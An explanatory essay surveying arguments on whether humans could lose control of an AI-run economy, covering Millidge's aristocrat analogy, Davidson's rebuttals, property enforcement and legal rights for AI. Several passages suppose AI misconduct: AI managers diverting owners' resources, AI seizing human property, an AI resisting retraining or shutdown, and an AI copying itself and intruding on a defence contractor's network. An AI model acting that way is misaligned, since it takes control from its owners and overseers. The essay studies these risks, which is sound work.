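In a 2024 essay, Beren Millidge argues against the idea that people could stay in control of an AI economy by owning it. He gives five reasons why European aristocrats lost their lead during the Industrial Revolution, and he expects the same to happen to human owners, even if they start with all the capital and nobody uses violence.

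For centuries, capital was mostly farmland, and everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. Capital then shifted to factories, canals and railways, which were riskier but earned more and could grow much faster, so manufacturers who started with little overtook families who had started with a great deal. In an AI economy, the valuable assets might be chips, AI systems or something that doesn't exist yet, and today's owners would have to move their money into those assets in time.

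An owner who can't tell which companies will succeed could try to buy a bit of everything, as an index fund does. Millidge doubts that this works when an economy is changing quickly. Index funds hold established companies, while most of the growth may happen in new ones, and a company that grows very fast may need so little outside money that its founders keep most of the shares. Suppose the old sectors of an economy are worth 100 and grow by 2% a year, and a new sector is worth 1 and grows by 30%. Someone who owns all of the old sectors and none of the new one starts with 99% of the economy. After twenty years her wealth has grown by about half, but her share of the economy has fallen to 44%.

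Owners also fail to collect all the value their property makes possible. A landlord who knows what a field yields can charge the farmer nearly all of the surplus, because the next farmer would pay the same. But if a manufacturer wants a riverside field for a mill, the landlord doesn't know what the site is worth to the manufacturer. He might charge double the farm rent while the mill earns many times that. Even a landlord who knew the site's value would have to compete with other landlords along the river. Millidge calls this value leakage, and he expects AI agents to use it to build up capital of their own. Cornwall's mineral lords and London's ducal landlords did better because they owned sites that businesses couldn't easily find elsewhere.

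The fourth reason is that the faster an economy grows, the sooner new fortunes dwarf the old ones. The fifth is that managers know more than investors and care more about the one company they run. Investors can usually prevent the worst abuses but do little else. Millidge expects AI managers to be smarter and faster than their shareholders and better at coordinating with each other, so people might lose real authority over the economy long before their share of its capital became small.

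He thinks most people could live far better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing, just as a moderately rich owner of a country house today has better medicine than a powerful lord once had. To prevent this, he proposes not building AI agents that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs without people.

### Losing one per cent at a time

A simple calculation illustrates Millidge's point about growth. Suppose human owners start with all the capital and lose 1% of their remaining share to newcomers in each round of investment. After 100 rounds they have 0.99^100 of the total, or about 37%, and after 300 rounds about 5%. If a round takes a year, their share takes a century to fall to 37%. If AI speeds up the economy so that a round takes a month, the same fall takes a little over eight years.

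The owners could still become much richer. If the economy grows by 5% a round, it reaches about 130 times its starting size after 100 rounds, and a 37% share of that is 48 times what the owners started with.

This calculation assumes that no capital returns to humans. If 1% of the newcomers' capital returns in each round through taxes, rent or sales, the human share is 57% after 100 rounds and never falls below half. If 4% returns, it never falls below 80%. The share settles at r/(l + r), where l is the fraction that leaks out in each round and r is the fraction that comes back. So Millidge has to show that the leak rate is much higher than the return rate, not just that some value must leak.

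AI systems would need land, energy and chips, and if humans kept hold of those, quite a lot of the wealth might flow back to them. It also matters who gains the wealth that existing owners lose. In the Industrial Revolution, the newcomers who gained it were people. If it goes to a 25-year-old who founds an AI company, humanity's share of capital stays the same, although most people's share shrinks. Humanity's share falls only if AI systems own capital, in law or in practice.

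### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at how people get their money. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% for more than a century. People earn money by being useful and spend it on things they want, so companies mostly make those things without anybody having to plan it. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to care what former workers want.

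Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen even if nobody intends it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. An employer needs years to train an engineer but can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Minimum wages and social security contributions apply to people but not to software. Students may stop training for work that AI seems likely to take over, which would leave employers even more dependent on AI.

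People could stay wealthy but lose their part in economic decisions, an outcome called relative disempowerment. This could go unnoticed because growth figures would look excellent. In the end, nearly all economic activity might consist of running computers for purposes that no human understands or cares about.

In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford basic necessities even though the economy is very rich. Suppose a family has an income of 100 and spends 30 on food, housing and energy. Its income then triples to 300, but AI companies' demand for land and electricity raises its basic costs twelvefold to 360. Films, medical advice and legal help may have become almost free, but the family still can't pay for all its food, housing and energy.

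In an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, suggested that relative loss would come first and might last a long time. People would live in luxury apartments while the machine economy doubled repeatedly, until something basic such as land or power ran short. A family living on an acre might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%. But he also said he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever.

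Some people don't think relative loss would be bad. An aristocrat who stopped the Industrial Revolution in 1800 would have kept more power, but his descendants might well have been worse off. On this view, how well people live matters more than whether humans dominate, and AI systems with sufficiently sophisticated minds may deserve a share in shaping the future, just as human children do when they grow up. This argument applies only to a peaceful change, not to one in which AI systems rob people or make the planet uninhabitable. It also assumes that AI systems will value something worthwhile, and nobody knows whether they will. And anyone can become content with a loss by changing what they want to fit it.

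### Where would the money go?

Tom Davidson, who has modelled how AI could speed up its own development, thinks the economic part of this argument is "unconvincing as stated". He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which humans own. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to what it costs to run them. If wages stay above that level, humans can tax them at more than 50%.

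Copying makes an AI economy different from the Industrial Revolution. Suppose an AI bookkeeper earns $3 an hour, and its chips and electricity cost $1 an hour. People will start more copies until the price of bookkeeping falls close to $1 an hour. The bookkeeper then has almost nothing left to invest, and the dollar goes to whoever owns the chips and the power station. A successful cotton manufacturer, by contrast, could save and expand for years before enough people learned to compete with him.

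A defender of the paper objected that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition should push their prices down to cost too. Yet some companies earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but he thinks they would come close.

If AI labour is that cheap, capital might matter more than it does now. Today, rich people often can't buy the results they want, because talented people are hard to recognise and many of them care about things other than money. Jeff Bezos, for example, founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had far more to spend on it, yet SpaceX became much more successful. Once an AI system can do the work of the best engineers, anyone with enough money can hire thousands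 of copies of it.

This is nearly the opposite of Millidge's prediction, and which one is right depends on who benefits from scarce talent. Early manufacturers could keep much of the money they made because few people knew how to run a factory. If owners can hire the equivalent of a great manufacturer for the price of electricity, old fortunes should grow, and newcomers would find it much harder to catch up. If AI systems, or the companies that train them, can charge more because they are scarce, Millidge is closer to the truth.

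Neither outcome would put most people in charge, because they own very little capital. They could also no longer bargain by refusing to work, and governments would need them less as taxpayers and soldiers. A government might still pay everyone an income, but it would have less to lose by stopping. Large reductions in inequality have mostly followed wars, revolutions, epidemics or the collapse of states, so a peaceful AI economy wouldn't necessarily spread ownership more evenly.

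Davidson agrees that the economics points strongly towards a few people owning most of the wealth, but he doubts that those few would lose control too. If people learn how to align AI reliably, he thinks every human losing power is about ten times less likely than a few people ending up with power or a misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

### Loyal stewards

A reader of Millidge's essay suggested imagining an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats owned some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of manufacturers and workers were wholly devoted to making those aristocrats richer. Millidge's managers could then no longer outwit their investors. If AI stewards were truly aligned with their owners, an owner would not need to worry about knowing less than her steward, because it would tell her whatever she needed to know and act on the rest as she would wish. In Aghion and Tirole's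 model, congruence would be 1 and she would lose no income through ignorance. She might also be able to keep up in new industries, because her steward would understand them as well as any other owner's steward.

She still wouldn't be making the decisions. Davidson doesn't mind that, because he thinks people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake. For him, it is enough that the decisions are good for people and that people can find out if they aren't.

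One of the paper's defenders replied to him by asking whom the stewards would be aligned with. Institutions would buy most of the AI systems and align them with their own interests, which may differ from those of the people in charge. Medieval kings had a lot of say over customs and could spend the money. The present king has neither power, though Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. An AI economy might similarly collect income in the name of its human owners and leave them little say over its use. In government, officials would be left approving whatever the AI systems proposed if the systems served the state as a whole, and a president would become a dictator if they served only him.

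Davidson asks why the few dozen people at the top of the leading governments and AI companies would let this happen, when each could ask a truthful AI whether he was about to lose his position. His critics reply that political leaders today often choose bad advisers even when better ones are available. A leader might also knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting his AI take over afterwards, and anyone who refused such a deal could lose to those who accepted it.

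A steward might also change what its owner wants. People with almost no money, running anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan, already influence American political discussion on X, including among its richest users. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems producing such material. But shareholders own today's clickbait companies without choosing the articles.

Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side. In his scenario, the AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully loyal either. To compete, an owner has to use systems that give her a little of what she wants and spend more than 99% of the resources on their own goals. People who object start fewer AI companies and so own less and less. Others persuade themselves that the AI systems' projects are worthwhile, or prefer AI that doesn't mention the problem. Davidson found this scenario more convincing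 than he had expected, though still much less likely than a direct grab for power by AI systems or by people.

### Would anyone enforce the owners' rights?

All these arguments assume that courts will go on protecting property. That protection matters more to people who can no longer work. A thirty-year-old who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. If nobody can earn a wage, everyone is in the pensioner's position. *Dos Capital* also points out that heavy taxes on wealth, which many people propose to share the gains from AI, are a mild way of overriding property rights.

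*On Owning Galaxies* disputes the idea that today's shareholders in AI companies will be able to exchange their shares for moons and galaxies. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Spanish, who had better weapons, took the Aztecs' gold. An AI far more capable than people could also take their property, or talk them into signing it away legally. Even a kind AI would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

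Another question in the essay is whether the head of an AI company who had secretly aligned a superhuman AI to himself would resign if his board told him to. Robert Stewart had to leave Standard Oil of Indiana after Rockefeller won the shareholders' vote in 1929, but only because the company's staff would have obeyed the new board and the courts would have backed it if necessary. An executive whose AI did all the work might not need anyone else to obey him.

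In a reply to the essay, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that the survival of property is one of several possible outcomes. AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and he thinks future systems may follow these, including the parts about obeying the law. To change this secretly, a chief executive would have to replace his safety researchers with loyal but very competent people and retrain the models over several months without anyone telling the government. Most of the politicians and executives involved would be rich and would have good reasons to preserve the system that made them rich.

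Others doubted that instructions written for chatbots would still control a system much smarter than the people who wrote them. They also pointed out that a company might collectively do what its chief executive couldn't do alone. Shareholders don't write these instructions, so someone with a thousand shares in an AI company would have no direct way to influence what its models valued. Even if the system obeyed its designers perfectly, she might depend on their generosity.

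### Property as a bargain among many AI systems

Property can exist without a government. Biologists use a simple model to explain why animals often respect each other's territories. Two animals want something worth 10 to either of them. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning 10 or suffering an injury worth −30, so a fight is worth −10 on average. Suppose everyone follows the rule "fight for what you hold, and give way when somebody else holds it". Each animal is the holder half the time, so it gets 5 on average. An animal that always fights gets 10 when it is the holder, because the other gives way, and −10 when it is the intruder, so it averages 0. An animal that never fights also averages less than 5. Once the rule is common, an animal that breaks it does worse than one that follows it.

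The rule depends on both sides risking harm in a fight. If the intruder is so strong that it always wins unharmed, it gains 10 every time it takes something. The Spanish had that kind of advantage over the Aztecs, and superhuman AI might have it over people. In that case, humans would need some other reason for AI systems to leave them alone.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) suggests that AI systems would have a reason not to take human property if they owned property under the same laws as humans. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. Similarly, a group of AI systems that robbed humans would alarm all the others, which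 might be robbed next. This wouldn't require humans to be strong, useful or even liked.

Assadi describes three cases in which AI systems might not respect human property. First, a single AI that quickly became stronger than everyone else combined would have no need to reassure others by respecting what they own. In January 2026 he put the chance of runaway software improvement at only 5% to 10%, because chips and fresh data would be in short supply. Second, AI systems might learn to coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules, though he doubts this because rational parties can still hide information from each other or break promises. Third, they might agree to respect only each other's property. He thinks this is most likely if a powerful society of AI systems meets human society suddenly, as British colonists met the Tasmanians, and less likely if many kinds of AI join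 human companies gradually.

The risk that AI systems will respect only each other's property seems more serious than he allows, because governments have often cancelled one kind of property and kept the rest. France abolished feudal dues but kept ordinary rents, and the United States freed the slaves but left most planters their land. Irish courts cut landlords' rents without making Irish shopkeepers fear for their shops. Other owners weren't frightened because they could see that their own property was in a different category, and AI systems might find "property that humans hold but can't manage" just as clear a category.

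Distance would make enforcement even harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if somebody conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so a shareholder who hopes to own a galaxy would need an enforcer already there.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Some lawyers think the best way to protect people is to give AI systems rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, starts from present law, under which a company owns its AI and can shut it down or retrain it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. This gives the AI a reason to resist and the company a reason to act first.

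Conflict between people and AI systems can be treated as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 10 if both are peaceful and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 12 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 2 instead of 10. Promising AI systems that nobody will shut them down doesn't solve this, because people can't credibly promise to honour it for ever, and whatever one side gains from the promise the other loses. Threatening to punish AI systems doesn't work either if they already expect to be shut down.

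Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A peace treaty between humans and AI would be unenforceable, because there might be no court left after a breach. But a court could enforce an ordinary sale, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer drug. Each sale leaves both sides a little better off, and the expected gains from billions of future sales could be worth more than winning a war.

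How well this works depends on what humans have to sell. Suppose an AI would get a one-time gain of 100 from destroying humanity, or 8 a year from trading with people. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, trading forever is worth 8 ÷ 0.05, or 160, so the AI does better by keeping the peace. If human work loses most of its value and trade is worth only 2 a year, trading forever is worth 40, and the AI does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect people to stay useful for longer than many others expect, because even an AI that is better at everything might leave lower-value jobs to humans and save its time for more valuable ones. But an AI that can easily copy itself may not be short of time. Assadi avoids this problem by relying on AI systems' need to trust each other, which would continue after people had nothing left to sell.

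Property rights for AI systems would improve the chance of peace, but they would also create the leak that Millidge describes. Davidson's answer to Millidge works best if AI systems can't own anything, so that all income goes to people. Davidson would want humans ultimately to own any company run by AI until there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. *Consider granting AIs freedom* favours letting AI systems own themselves, but acknowledges that the idea seems risky and would probably be very unpopular.

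In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. They describe a man in 2030 who lets an AI speed up his home internet and declines to hear the technical details. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' AI systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which AI was responsible. An A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which it would need to make any contract or payment. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, and the law could trace whatever the manager did with it to a human.

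This would make the separation of ownership and control official. Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be human, whereas an A-corp could have no human in charge. The owner would have legal title and some liability. But Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to value the company because its resources help them achieve their own goals, so some of its money might serve the managers rather than the owner. An owner who couldn't understand the accounts would have trouble telling which spending served whom.

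Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that the law has treated Roman associations, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers as legal persons. Human officeholders always acted for them, and a court could find, question and replace those officeholders. She argues that making AI systems legal persons is neither necessary nor enough to govern them, and that what matters is whether anyone can enforce the rules.

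### Who owns what an AI earns?

An AI's owner might also lose track of it, or pretend to. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers, takes payments and pays for its own servers. If the records of its ownership disappeared, it could keep running, and the tax office wouldn't know whom to bill. AI agents can also create other agents that nobody asked for. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody would own these, and has warned that people might deliberately give up ownership of an AI to use its services tax-free.

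Fagan thinks old property rules can settle who owns an AI and its earnings. If the AI can be traced to someone, that person should own both, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. If it can't be traced and runs on a large cloud company's servers, ownership should go to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes control of it. If doing so would cost more than the AI is worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

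The rule for untraceable AI would give ownership to people or companies able to break into and operate a runaway system, rather than to the savers who are supposed to live on the proceeds of an AI economy. Untraceable AI would also weaken the plan to tax AI income and give the revenue to everyone, because a government can't tax an owner it can't find.

### Aristocrats and human owners compared

| | Landed aristocrats | Human owners of an AI economy |
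|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Most of the capital, and control of government | Nearly all of the capital, and control of government |
| Who understands the new sources of wealth | Manufacturers | AI systems, probably by a much wider margin |
| Rivals' political rights | They won the vote | AI systems have no vote |
| Rivals' savings | They could save from profits and wages | Competition between copies may leave little to save |
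| Rivals' aims | Aristocrats couldn't choose them | Developers can partly choose them |
| Owners' other options | Heirs could marry money or learn a trade | People may have no work worth paying for |
| Speed | Several generations | Perhaps a few years |

The comparison is weakest in politics. British peers lost their veto because other people won votes, and the Irish landlords lost their land for much the same reason. In an AI economy humans would be the voters, so they could tax AI companies, regulate them or forbid AI systems to own property. But their elected leaders would need enough understanding to write laws that worked and the power to enforce them. If the police, the tax office and the army ran on AI, enforcing a law against AI systems would depend on other AI systems.

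The aristocrats' fall was probably gentler because their rivals were also human. Voters who taxed the Duke of Westminster still thought of him as a fellow citizen with a right to a house and a fair trial. Humans who lost their position to AI systems would need those systems to care about them for some reason other than shared humanity.

People can, however, influence the goals of AI systems by training them and correcting them when the training goes wrong, whereas nobody in 1780 could decide what cotton manufacturers would want. This is the best reason to expect humans to do better than the aristocracy did. But at present a few companies do nearly all of that training, and their own shareholders have little say in it. If the systems come to understand their work far better than the people who check it, those people may also no longer be able to tell when the training has gone wrong.
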